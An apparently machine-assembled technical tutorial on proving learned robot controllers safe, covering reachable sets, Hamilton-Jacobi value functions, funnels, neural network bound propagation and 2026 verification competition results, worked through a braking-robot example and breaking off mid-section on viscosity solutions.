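# Certifying learned robot controllers with reachable sets, Hamilton-Jacobi methods and funnels

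## The safety claim and three ways to prove it

A learned controller is a control law, usually a neural network, that is trained rather than derived by an engineer. Many times a second, it reads the robot's state (positions, speeds, joint angles) and sends a command to the motors. Such controllers fly racing drones and keep four-legged robots upright on rough ground. Training tunes them on the situations that arise in simulation or on the robot, but gives no guarantee about any others. Certifying a learned controller means proving, from a mathematical model of the robot, that no state in a specified set leads to a failure such as a collision or a fall.

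Control theory has three families of methods for proving safety. Forward reachability computes every state the robot can reach from a given set of starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failures to find the states from which no controller could avoid them. Funnel methods draw a region around a planned motion and prove that the robot stays inside it. All three cover whole sets of states, while a test run covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances.

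### What test runs leave open

Controllers for robot arms are usually tested in only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). Even if n independent trials all succeed, the true failure rate can still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). This bound is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Lowering it to one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

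More runs make that number more precise, but it remains an average over whatever conditions the testers sampled. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, showed how little such an average can reveal about the worst case. They took a simple learned walking controller for a simulated four-legged robot and applied four standard push tests, with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. Then they trained a second network to choose the pushes, under the same force limit, and it made the robot fall every time. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics also tried, using joysticks for five minutes each, and three of them succeeded. The random tests correctly showed that the robot very rarely falls under random pushes, but they did not reveal the particular sequence of pushes that makes it fall.

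The same group attacked a much stronger controller that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held in tunnels and caves. Misleading speed commands, combined with errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its tilt, made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, but the attack failed when the errors were capped at 2°.

An average failure rate can also hide a known defect. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), a study of surgical robots, compared a faulty controller with its repaired version over four runs of 4,603 random simulations each. The faulty version failed in 3.33% of them and the repaired version in 3.39%. The faulty version looked worse only in tests near the motors' limits, with 47 failures in 775 tests against 32 in 753, and chance alone could produce a gap that large.

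The underlying problem is that the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 test values per variable, a robot with two state variables has 10,000 combinations. For a legged robot with twelve joints, the joint angles and speeds alone make 24 variables and 10^48 combinations, even without varying the disturbances. Testing all of these would still leave the states between the test values untested.

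### What a provable claim contains

Nobody can prove that a robot is "safe" without qualification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic pattern that many specifications follow: if certain assumptions hold, the system guarantees certain properties. For a robot controller, the assumptions and the guarantee consist of six items, and a very small example can show them all.

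A robot drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is p, in metres, and its speed towards the wall is v, in metres per second. They change according to

p' = −v,  v' = u + d

where the prime marks a rate of change, u is the acceleration that the controller commands and d is the disturbance: a slope, a draught, a worn brake. Negative u slows the approach, and negative v means that the robot is backing away.

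These two equations are the *dynamics model*. The number of variables in the state, here two, is the state dimension, and it largely determines how much computation each method needs. Some models may need more detail than this one. For example, a digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its command constant in between. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) include that delay in the model and require safety at every moment, including between readings.

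The *control limits* are |u| ≤ 2 m/s². Without them, a controller could stop from any speed in any distance. The *disturbance bound* is |d| ≤ 0.5 m/s². It doesn't assign probabilities to disturbances, so the claim has to hold for every disturbance within the bound, including one that constantly pushes towards the wall.

The *failure set*, p ≤ 0, contains only the states in which the harm has already happened, so being outside it now does not guarantee safety a second later. *Physical AI* points out that a robot inside its position limit may be moving too fast to stop before crossing it. For example, a robot ten centimetres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s is still outside the failure set but will hit the wall.

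The last two parts of the claim are the *starting set*, say every state with p between 8 and 10 m and v between 2 and 3 m/s, and the *horizon*, say 5 seconds. The full claim for a learned controller π is that, from every state in the starting set and under every disturbance within the bound, the command u = π(p, v) respects the control limits and keeps p above 0 for 5 seconds. Extending this from a finite horizon to all time requires an argument by induction, which Hellwig and colleagues set out. It relies on finding a set of states to which the robot is sure to return after each control step, without touching the failure set on the way. If this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps.

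The claim concerns the model, and a wrong model or a bad sensor can undo it on the real machine.

### Three questions about the braking robot

*Does this fixed controller stay safe from these starts?* With u = π(p, v) filled in, robot and controller form a single system, the closed loop, and only the start and the disturbance can still vary. The **forward reachable set** at time t collects everything they can lead to:

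R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀, and d(s) in D for all s from 0 to t }

Here x is the state (p, v), X₀ is the starting set and D is the disturbance bound. The union of these sets over all times up to the horizon is the forward reachable tube, and the claim holds if the tube does not intersect the failure set. The check must cover the whole tube, not just the last set, because the equations let the robot pass through the wall. It could go ten centimetres past the wall, reverse, and be two metres clear when the 5 seconds end.

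*From which states could any controller stay safe?* This question covers every controller that obeys the same limits. The **backward reachable tube** contains every state from which the worst disturbance can force the robot into the failure set within the horizon, whatever the controller does. All other states form the **safe set**. The usual precise definition is a game between control and disturbance. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as safe if, for every strategy of the disturbance, some control signal keeps the motion out of the failure set. The strategy may depend on current and past commands but not on later ones, so the disturbance is still chosen after the command at each moment. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is reasonable even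 for wind, which does not react to the controller: among all possible winds, one will be the worst for the command chosen.

One function can show which states are safe. Take a margin g(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it; for the braking robot, g can simply be p. The **value function** V(x) is the smallest margin the robot reaches over the horizon under the best control and the worst disturbance. A state is safe if V is positive, and it belongs to the backward reachable tube if V is zero or negative. Hirsch and colleagues found that well-known versions of this theorem lack a condition. The failure set must include its own boundary, and the rates of change that the disturbance can cause must form a convex set, one without gaps. The braking robot meets both conditions, since p ≤ 0 includes p = 0 and d ranges over a whole interval. In their counterexample,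 the disturbance can only be +1 or −1, and the controller can still avoid failure from some states with value zero.

Conventions differ between papers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses the opposite sign, so a positive value means failure. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) changes the order of the moves, fixing the entire control signal first and then choosing the disturbance in response. This can only enlarge the set of states that count as lost.

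A **funnel** bounds how far the robot can stray from a given plan. Suppose the plan is to brake gently and stop one metre short of the wall. Disturbances will push the robot off that motion, and a tracking controller will push it back. The funnel is a time-varying region F(t) around the plan such that a state starting in F(0) is in F(t) at every later time t in the plan, under any disturbance within the bound. If no F(t) touches p ≤ 0, the plan is safe to carry out. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2017) gives an example of why the funnel's width matters. A drone in a forest can roll sharply and pass the trees at a distance, or fly straight and pass them closely. The close pass may be the better choice, even though it leaves less clearance, because gusts disturb the drone far more during a sharp roll.

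When the plan is a single resting point, such as standing still one metre from the wall, the corresponding set is the **region of attraction**, which contains all starting states from which the closed loop is sure to settle at that point. The definition has no time horizon. It also assumes no disturbance, because a persistent one usually keeps a robot from settling exactly. Versions that allow a disturbance guarantee only that the robot ends up near the point. The robot might still overshoot through the wall before settling, so a safety claim also needs a proof that motions starting in the region stay clear of the failure set.

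Forward set propagation suits the question about a fixed controller, Hamilton-Jacobi methods suit the question about any controller, and funnels suit the question about a plan. *On the distributed backward reachability problem for large scale systems* (2021) similarly describes forward reachability as mostly for verification and backward reachability as particularly useful for designing controllers. These pairings are usual but not strict. Wetzlinger and Althoff answer the backward question by propagating sets, and they handle well over a hundred state variables, provided that the dynamics are linear. Hamilton-Jacobi solvers usually work on a grid of states, and Ganai and colleagues report practical use up to six dimensions.

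If some of the starting states lie in the backward reachable tube, no controller can make the claim true, so more training won't help. If all of them lie in the safe set and the forward check still fails, either the controller is unsafe or the check was too coarse.

### Which errors are dangerous

According to *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), one can compute the exact reachable set only in rare special cases. In other cases, a method can compute an **outer approximation**, which is guaranteed to contain the true set, or an **inner approximation**, which is guaranteed to lie inside it. Which one a proof needs depends on how it uses the set.

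| Set | Approximation needed | What an error the other way does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable set | Outer | Misses a collision that can happen |
| Backward reachable tube | Outer | Passes a doomed state as safe |
| Safe set | Inner | Admits states that no controller can save |
| Funnel | Outer | Lets a plan pass too close to an obstacle |
| Region of attraction | Inner | Promises recovery from states that never recover |

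When the target is a place to reach rather than avoid, the control steers towards it and the disturbance steers away from it, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes. The backward set then contains the states from which the system is certain to reach the target, so a proof needs an inner approximation of that set.

An approximation that errs on the safe side can still fail to prove a safe system safe, a problem called conservatism. For example, an outer approximation of the braking robot's reachable states may touch the wall when the true set stops half a metre short, which produces a spurious counterexample. We can't tell from the outer approximation alone whether the collision is real, so the verdict is "unknown". If an inner approximation of the same forward set also touches the wall, the collision is real.

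### Three strengths of guarantee

A **sound proof** comes from a method that never returns "safe" wrongly for the model it was given, though it may often return "unknown". In practice, the mathematics is more reliably sound than the software. Hellwig and colleagues note that reachability tools compute with rounded numbers, and that nobody had formally verified any tool that works with zonotopes, the symmetric many-sided shapes in which many such tools store their sets. They use a fast tool to find the sets and a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to check a short piece of evidence for each step.

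A **numerical approximation** approaches the true answer as the computation gets finer, but at any given resolution there is no proof of which direction it errs in. Hamilton-Jacobi solutions on a grid are usually of this kind. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, call them accurate up to numerical precision, and *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) notes in a footnote that the precision depends on settings such as mesh size and time step. The computed safe set may therefore be slightly off, and it may include some unsafe states.

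A **statistical guarantee** bounds the share of failing states at a stated confidence. In the form that Chilakamarri and colleagues use, the analyst picks two small numbers, ε and β. With confidence of at least 1 − β, a state drawn at random from the claimed safe set has a probability of at most ε of leading to failure. The bound for test runs without a failure has the same form, and 20 such runs give ε = 13.9% at β = 5%. Better methods reach a far smaller ε by drawing many more samples in simulation, but they still have the limitation that Shi and colleagues exposed. The failing states may be concentrated in one region of the state space, and a robot that keeps entering that region will fail much more often than ε suggests.

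Many certificates combine results of different strengths. Suppose a sound forward check shows that the braking robot stays clear of the wall for 5 seconds and ends up inside a safe set computed on a grid. Safety is then proved for the first 5 seconds, but the claim that some controller can keep the robot safe afterwards rests only on a numerical approximation. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to express the overall confidence in such a combination as one number.

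## Checking a finished neural controller by propagating sets forward

After training, a neural controller is a fixed function, so the same state always produces the same command. The forward check works one control period at a time, computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. If the braking robot's controller reads the state every 0.1 s, checking the 5-second claim takes 50 rounds of the same calculation.

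### One round of the calculation

1. Enclose the current states in a set with a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set.
3. Push the set through the dynamics for one control period, holding the command constant and letting the disturbance vary within its bound. This gives one set for the end of the period and a larger one for every moment during it. Check the larger one against the failure set.
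4. Widen the result by the error of every approximation made on the way, such as terms dropped from a series.
5. Simplify the description of the set, which has grown longer in the process, by replacing it with a slightly larger set that takes fewer numbers to store. Then begin again.

A short induction shows that the method is sound. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write it out for a general system. Let R_k be the true set of states after k periods and R̂_k the computed one, and let Φ turn a set of states into the set of everything they can become one period later. At the start the two sets are equal. Suppose that R̂_k contains R_k. A larger set of states can only lead to more successors, and steps 2 to 5 only ever enlarge the result, so

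R̂_{k+1} ⊇ Φ(R̂_k) ⊇ Φ(R_k) = R_{k+1}

and the computed set contains the true one after every period. If the computed sets miss the wall, so do the true ones, and the tool can answer "proven".

When a computed set touches the wall, the tool can only return "unknown", because the contact doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe. Proving that requires finding an actual run that hits the wall.

### Bounding the network

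A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The most common choice is the ReLU, h = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, and it does this by replacing the kink in the ReLU with two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for a neuron whose input lies between a and b:

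αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),  for a < 0 < b and any α from 0 to 1

If the input z to a ReLU neuron cannot change sign over the region, the neuron outputs z throughout the region or 0 throughout it, and needs no approximation. Only neurons whose inputs can take both signs add error.

Suppose that the braking robot's controller had just one neuron, with z = 10v − 19.5, and gave the command u = −1.35 − 0.14h. For speeds between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, the two lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.25. The command falls as h rises, so the upper line for h gives the lower limit on u, and the lower line gives the upper limit. Replacing z by 10v − 19.5 leaves

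−0.7v − 0.02 ≤ u ≤ −0.7v + 0.015

This is a narrow band that slopes with the speed. It shows how large the command can be and how the command depends on the state.

For deeper networks, CROWN starts from the output and works back one layer at a time. At each neuron it picks whichever line keeps the bound valid, then substitutes the weights of the previous layer, until the formula depends only on the robot's state. Li and colleagues estimate that one pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation of training. Working backwards also lets terms cancel. If two neurons both carry the speed v and the output is their difference, the true output is 0, and CROWN finds 0. For speeds between 1.9 and 2.0, pushing intervals forward gives a range from −0.1 to 0.1, because it treats the two neurons' values as independent.

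### Why sets explode

Take the robot at a moment when its speed is between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, and suppose that a crude bound puts the network's output between −1.6 and −1.2 m/s². With |d| ≤ 0.5, the speed after 0.1 s is

- at least 1.9 + 0.1 × (−1.6 − 0.5) = 1.69 m/s
- at most 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.2 + 0.5) = 1.93 m/s

The robot has braked, but the uncertainty about its speed has grown from 0.10 to 0.24 m/s.

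Some of that growth is not real, because the upper figure combines the fastest robot with the gentlest braking and the lower figure combines the slowest robot with the hardest braking. A controller that brakes harder at higher speeds never produces either combination. Everett, Habibi and How criticised earlier methods in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for bounding the commands first and then applying both extremes at every state. Their method keeps the command as a linear function of the measured state, with extra terms for sensor noise and disturbances.

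Suppose bound propagation gives u = −0.7v ± 0.05. The band is wider than in the one-neuron example because a real network has many kinks. The new speed is 0.93v ± 0.005 ± 0.05, which lies between 1.712 and 1.915 m/s, a width of about 0.20. Half of that width is real uncertainty from the disturbance, which a better calculation could not remove.

The saving of 0.04 m/s compounds over repeated rounds. Let w be the width of the speed range, and suppose that the same band holds in every round. With the link between command and speed, each round turns w into 0.93w + 0.11. If the calculation keeps only the range of possible commands, w becomes 1.07w + 0.11, because the term −0.7v, which actually pulls the speeds together, is counted as additional uncertainty. After 50 rounds, the first calculation gives a width of about 1.5 m/s and the second about 48 m/s, although the controller is the same and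 behaves well in both. Practitioners say in such cases that the reachable set has exploded.

### Shapes that keep track of dependencies

The simplest set is a box, with one interval for each state variable. It takes two numbers per variable to store, but it doesn't record how the variables depend on each other. For example, after a second of braking, the robots that started faster are nearer the wall, so the true set of positions and speeds is slanted. A box around that set also includes robots that are near and slow or far and fast, combinations that may not occur.

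A zonotope can follow the slant. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_q, called generators, and contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q,  with each β between −1 and 1

Multiplying the whole set by a matrix requires multiplying only its centre and generators, so linear dynamics cause no error. Each disturbance and approximation adds generators, so step 5 merges the less important ones into a box to stop the list from growing without end.

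Zonotopes are always convex, but the states reachable under a neural controller often form a bent shape. *Polynomial zonotopes* allow products and powers of shared factors, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) applies them to controllers because convex enclosures are often too loose for a proof. It encloses a ReLU in a curved band, which follows the bend more closely than a band between two parallel lines.

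A *Taylor model* writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the error. The calculation above gave a very simple one, in which the speed after one period is 0.93 times the starting speed, plus or minus 0.055. Because position and speed are both polynomials in the same starting values, Taylor models preserve the dependence between them from round to round. Pushing Taylor models through a network is harder. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), linear ones become too loose because each layer adds its error without accounting for how later layers transform it, and higher-order ones often take too much computation. The paper instead bounds the network with CROWN and forces the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, as in the one-neuron example. The output is then a linear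 function plus an interval, which is again a Taylor model.

### What four tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four of them handled 12 benchmark problems with neural controllers, all on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the dynamics. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the dynamics, but CROWN-Reach uses CROWN for the network and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. immrax uses intervals or flat-sided shapes together with CROWN. It assumes that the controller acts continuously, while the benchmarks hold each command for a control period, so its results apply to a slightly different closed loop.

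The table gives selected results as the time to a proof in seconds. If the tool had to split the starting set, the number of pieces is in brackets. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Problem (state variables) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart with rotating arm, ReLU controller (4) | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) | – |
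| Double pendulum, first controller (4) | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) | – |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Cart-pole (4) | 227, smaller start | unknown | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training (4) | 412, with splitting | 135 (640) | not proved | – |
| Navigation, set-based training (4) | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 | 33 (225) |

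No tool is best on every problem. CORA verified the quadrotor about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach but failed on a double pendulum that two other tools verified. If one tool returns "unknown", it is worth trying another, or splitting the initial set into smaller pieces and running the same tool again.

The quadrotor result shows that set propagation can handle a system with 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The drone has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within 5 seconds. Its six position and velocity variables may start anywhere within ±0.4, but its three angles and three turning rates start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover a drone that starts one degree off level. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range for those six variables was ±0.004, a hundred times narrower.

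Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, even though it has only four state variables and linear dynamics. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. In the worst starting state, it moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure has almost no room for error from the start. Simulated runs look stable, but the sets CORA computes grow enormously over the 40 seconds. The nonlinear speed rule plays no part in computing these sets, so it can't fully explain the difficulty, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to it. JuliaReach did find a proof with the range of starting speeds halved, which makes the sets smaller and leaves more room below the limit.

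In the cart-pole problem, a cart balances a pole by moving left and right. The controller acts every 0.02 s and the claim covers the period from 8 to 10 s, so the analysis has to follow 500 control steps, each of which can add error. CORA proved the claim only for a starting set with every side cut to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. A short control period is usually good for a robot, but it makes this kind of proof harder. Sasaki and colleagues also suspect that the high control frequency causes the difficulty here.

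The tools also found controllers that break their specifications. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with sets, since rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation misleading. This showed that the benchmark's airplane controller leaves its safe region, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found violations too. Two of immrax's results need care. Because it assumes continuous control, immrax found a violation in a single-pendulum problem that the other three tools proved safe. On a problem about turning a rigid body, its results table lists the specification as violated, but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

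These problems are still easier than those most real robots pose. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. Apart from an aircraft problem in which the pilot has some choice of acceleration, only one benchmark includes disturbances, and its bound is 0.0001. By comparison, the braking robot's disturbance bound is a quarter of its control limit. The tools also reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025 on the same 12 problems, although JuliaReach became faster and cut its double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

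### Sharp switches and the Taylor limit

Some controllers blend two behaviours with a smooth switch, or gate. The braking robot could cruise when far from the wall and brake when near it, giving cruising a weight of σ((p − 3)/τ). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and τ sets how sharply the weight changes around p = 3 m. Most tools push a set through the gate by replacing the gate with a Taylor polynomial, which matches its value and derivatives at the middle of the set, and adding a bound on the error. Xie and Alanwar proved that this approach works only for sets up to a certain width.

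The limit comes from the complex numbers. For real x, σ(x/τ) is smooth everywhere, but at x = ±iπτ its denominator is zero and the function blows up. A Taylor series converges only within a circle around its midpoint that reaches as far as the nearest such point. If the midpoint is a distance m from the switch, the radius of this circle is

d = √(m² + π²τ²)

When half the width of the set, w, is greater than d, the error grows roughly as (w/d)^N with the degree N of the polynomial, so adding terms makes the enclosure worse. The distance d is smallest at m = 0, exactly on the switch, where it equals πτ. With τ = 0.1 m, the braking robot's set can extend only 31 cm to either side of the switch before this happens. If the robot's possible positions still span 2 m when they straddle the switch, a high-degree Taylor polynomial cannot enclose the gate tightly.

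*Chebyshev polynomials* remove this limit. The tool fits the function at points spread over the whole interval and no longer relies on its derivatives at one point. Convergence then requires only an ellipse around the interval that avoids the bad points, and the ellipse can be as thin as necessary. For a set centred on the switch, each additional degree reduces the error by a factor of about

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²)

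which is greater than 1 for every width. In the 2-metre example, ρ is about 1.36. Wider sets need a higher degree, roughly in proportion to their width, but no width is out of reach. For σ(x) between −4 and 4, where the Taylor limit is π, Xie and Alanwar compared polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor error was 3.46, more than three times the function's entire range, while the Chebyshev error was 0.00044.

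In complete closed loops, the gain is much smaller. With degree 4, the Chebyshev version could verify starting sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version could in most of the test systems with smooth switches or similar functions, and up to 1.67 times as wide for a cart with a rotating arm. Both versions put part of the set back into a box after every step, and Xie and Alanwar traced most of the remaining error to this. On the published ARCH-COMP starting sets they tried, the two versions agreed to eight digits. A small gain can still determine whether verification succeeds. For two systems with starting sets chosen between the widest that each version could verify, the Taylor enclosure blew up at steps 17 and 21, while the Chebyshev version verified all 100 steps.

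The change does not help ReLU networks, because they are piecewise linear. The proofs also cover only a discretised model, in which a fixed formula computes each state from the previous one. Certifying the continuous motion would also require an error bound for each step and an enclosure of the motion between steps. Existing methods can provide both.

### Smaller pieces, easier networks and exact sets

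All of these approximations are tighter on smaller sets, so the usual remedy is to split the set and check each piece. Everett and colleagues compared their fast linear bounds with a slower, tighter method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that takes more computation. With splitting, the linear bounds reduced conservatism tenfold in half the time. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which people also use to check stability conditions, splits along the variable that contributes most to the uncertainty in the bound and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

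The amount of computation depends on how many variables need splitting. Halving each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces, and halving each of the 24 joint variables of a legged robot gives almost 17 million. Over time, disturbances also undo the benefit of splitting. Halving the braking robot's range of starting speeds from 0.10 to 0.05 m/s reduces the width after one period from 0.20 to 0.16 m/s, but after 50 periods the difference is only about 0.001 m/s. If the enclosures are tight only for small sets, the tool has to keep splitting the sets as it propagates them.

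Another remedy is to train the network so that it is easy to check. Set-based training computes each update from whole sets of states instead of single states, and it penalizes the network for loose enclosures. The competition's two navigation controllers have the same architecture and the same task of steering around an obstacle to a goal, but only one was trained this way. CORA took 412 seconds to check the conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to check the set-trained one. The set-trained controller was also easier for the other tools to check, and JuliaReach could verify only that one.

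In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025), CROWN computes the reachable boxes for the whole horizon in every training round. The training penalty includes the boxes' overlap with obstacles, their distance from the goal and their volume. Two controllers for a simple wheeled vehicle drove almost identically, but the one trained with a high weight on volume had much tighter boxes than the one trained with a low weight. This suggests that much of the looseness depends on how the network represents its behaviour, and that training can remove it without changing the behaviour much.

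A further penalty discourages the boxes from growing near the goal. In one experiment, the box after 23 steps lay entirely inside the box after 22. Every state in the earlier box therefore leads back into it, so the vehicle can never leave. This extends the finite-horizon proof to all time, by the same kind of induction that Hellwig and colleagues use.

Set-based training requires a reachability calculation in every round, and the vehicle's controller took 20,000 rounds. The starting set, the goal and the obstacles must also be known during training. The largest example is a drone model with six state variables, which cover position and velocity but not tilt. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that penalties only encourage safety, so the finished controller still has to pass the check.

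For a ReLU network, *hybrid zonotopes* can represent the set of outputs exactly. They add variables that can only be −1 or 1, one per neuron, to record whether the neuron is active. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses these exact sets in training. The method calculates how far the input set would have to shrink before its outputs just touched the unsafe region, and adjusts the network until the input set would have to grow to touch it. The final check is an optimisation problem with binary variables, and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with their number. The experiments use networks with up to 240 neurons.

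Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat some neurons exactly and approximate others. They rank the neurons whose inputs can take both signs by the area of the triangle that a straight-line approximation would put around the kink. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their yes-or-no variables, up to a limit that the user sets, and the others are approximated. A higher limit gives a tighter set but takes more computation, and a high enough limit makes the set exact.

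## Computing the largest safe set on a grid

When the forward check fails for some starting states, the value function V shows whether any controller could keep the robot safe if it started in them. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes V backwards from the end of the horizon.

### From a margin to an equation

As before, g is the margin at this moment (p for the braking robot), and V is the smallest margin from this moment on under the best control and the worst disturbance. V now also depends on the time t, because less of the horizon remains as time passes. At the final time T, only the current margin remains, so V(x, T) = g(x).

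To find V at earlier times, split the future into a short step of length Δ and everything after it. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin after the step, whichever is lower. For small Δ, this gives

V(x, t) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)Δ, t + Δ) }

Here f is the rate of change of the state, so x + fΔ is the state after the step. The inner minimum finds the worst disturbance for each command u, and the outer maximum picks the command whose worst case is best. Starting from the known values at time T, the formula gives V one step earlier, then two, and so on. This backward recursion is called dynamic programming.

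Over a short step, V changes by about Δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V · f). The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, and ∇V · f multiplies each of these slopes by the speed at which that variable is changing and adds up the results. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and letting Δ shrink to zero gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

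The minimum of two terms is zero when neither is negative and at least one is zero. The first term, g − V, cannot be negative because the period V covers includes the present, and it is zero when the worst moment is now.

The second term is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves, when both sides play optimally. ∂V/∂t accounts for the time remaining, and the max-min part, called the Hamiltonian, accounts for the motion. When the worst moment still lies ahead, the second term is zero, because the worst future margin stays the same until that moment arrives. When the worst moment is now and the robot is already moving away from danger, the second term can be positive.

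Chilakamarri and colleagues use the version without a disturbance, which drops the inner minimum and has Bellman's name in place of Isaacs's.

### The braking robot solved by hand

For the braking robot, the Hamiltonian contains −v ∂V/∂p + (u + d) ∂V/∂v. Extra speed towards the wall can only reduce the future margin, so ∂V/∂v is negative while the robot approaches. The best command is then u = −2 and the worst disturbance is d = +0.5, which leaves a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². The robot stops after v²/(2 × 1.5) metres, so over a long enough horizon

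V = p − v²/3 for v > 0,  V = p for v ≤ 0

This V solves the equation. For v > 0, its slopes are 1 in p and −2v/3 in v, so the second term is −v + 1.5 × 2v/3 = 0. The first term is v²/3, which is positive. For v ≤ 0, the first term is zero and the second is −v, which is zero or positive.

An approaching robot is therefore safe when p is greater than v²/3. It needs more than 1.33 m at 2 m/s and more than 3 m at 3 m/s. Without the disturbance, the limit would be v²/4, which is 1.0 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s. In the starting set of the example claim, the worst state is 8 m from the wall at 3 m/s. Its value is 5 m, so a safe controller exists for the whole starting set. To test the learned controller π, one can replace the maximum over u with the single command π(x). V then gives the worst future margin under π.

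The gradient also gives the best safe action, the command that maximizes ∇V · f. At 3 m/s, ∂V/∂v is −2, so each additional metre per second reduces the margin by two metres, and the best safe action is to brake as hard as possible. Because the command enters the dynamics linearly, the best choice always lies at one of its limits. The robot can take other actions while V is well above zero, and a safety filter imposes the best safe action only when V gets close to zero.

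Chilakamarri and colleagues use the same property for robots whose dynamics f are available only through a simulator, not as a formula. They simulate each extreme command and estimate the Hamiltonian from the resulting motion. If the best command lies between the extremes, the estimate is too low and the computed backward reachable tube is too large, which is an error on the safe side.

The robot can stop within 5 seconds from any speed up to 7.5 m/s, so a longer horizon would not change V for those speeds. Once V stops changing everywhere, it holds for all time. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* that, for systems without a disturbance, the resulting safe set is the largest one in which a controller can keep the robot forever. Any larger set would include a state with a negative value, from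 which every sequence of commands ends in a violation.

### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The derivation assumed that V has a gradient at every state. The braking robot's V does, but most value functions have kinks. Suppose a robot drives towards a pillar and can pass it on either side. V is the larger of the values of the left and right routes. Directly in front of the pillar the two values are equal, and V has a crease there, like the bottom of a valley. Where a disturbance has two equally bad options, V has a ridge instead.

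At a kink there is no gradient to put into the equation, and ignoring those points would leave far too many solutions. For example, suppose a robot has its motors off in a corridor 2 m wide, where gusts can push it either way at up to 1 m/s. If y is its signed distance in metres from the centre line, the gusts need at least T(y) = 1 − |y| seconds to push it into a wall. The slope of T is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so T satisfies |T'| = 1 everywhere except at the centre. But any zigzag that has slopes of 1 and −1 and is zero at both walls also satisfies this equation everywhere except at its kinks.

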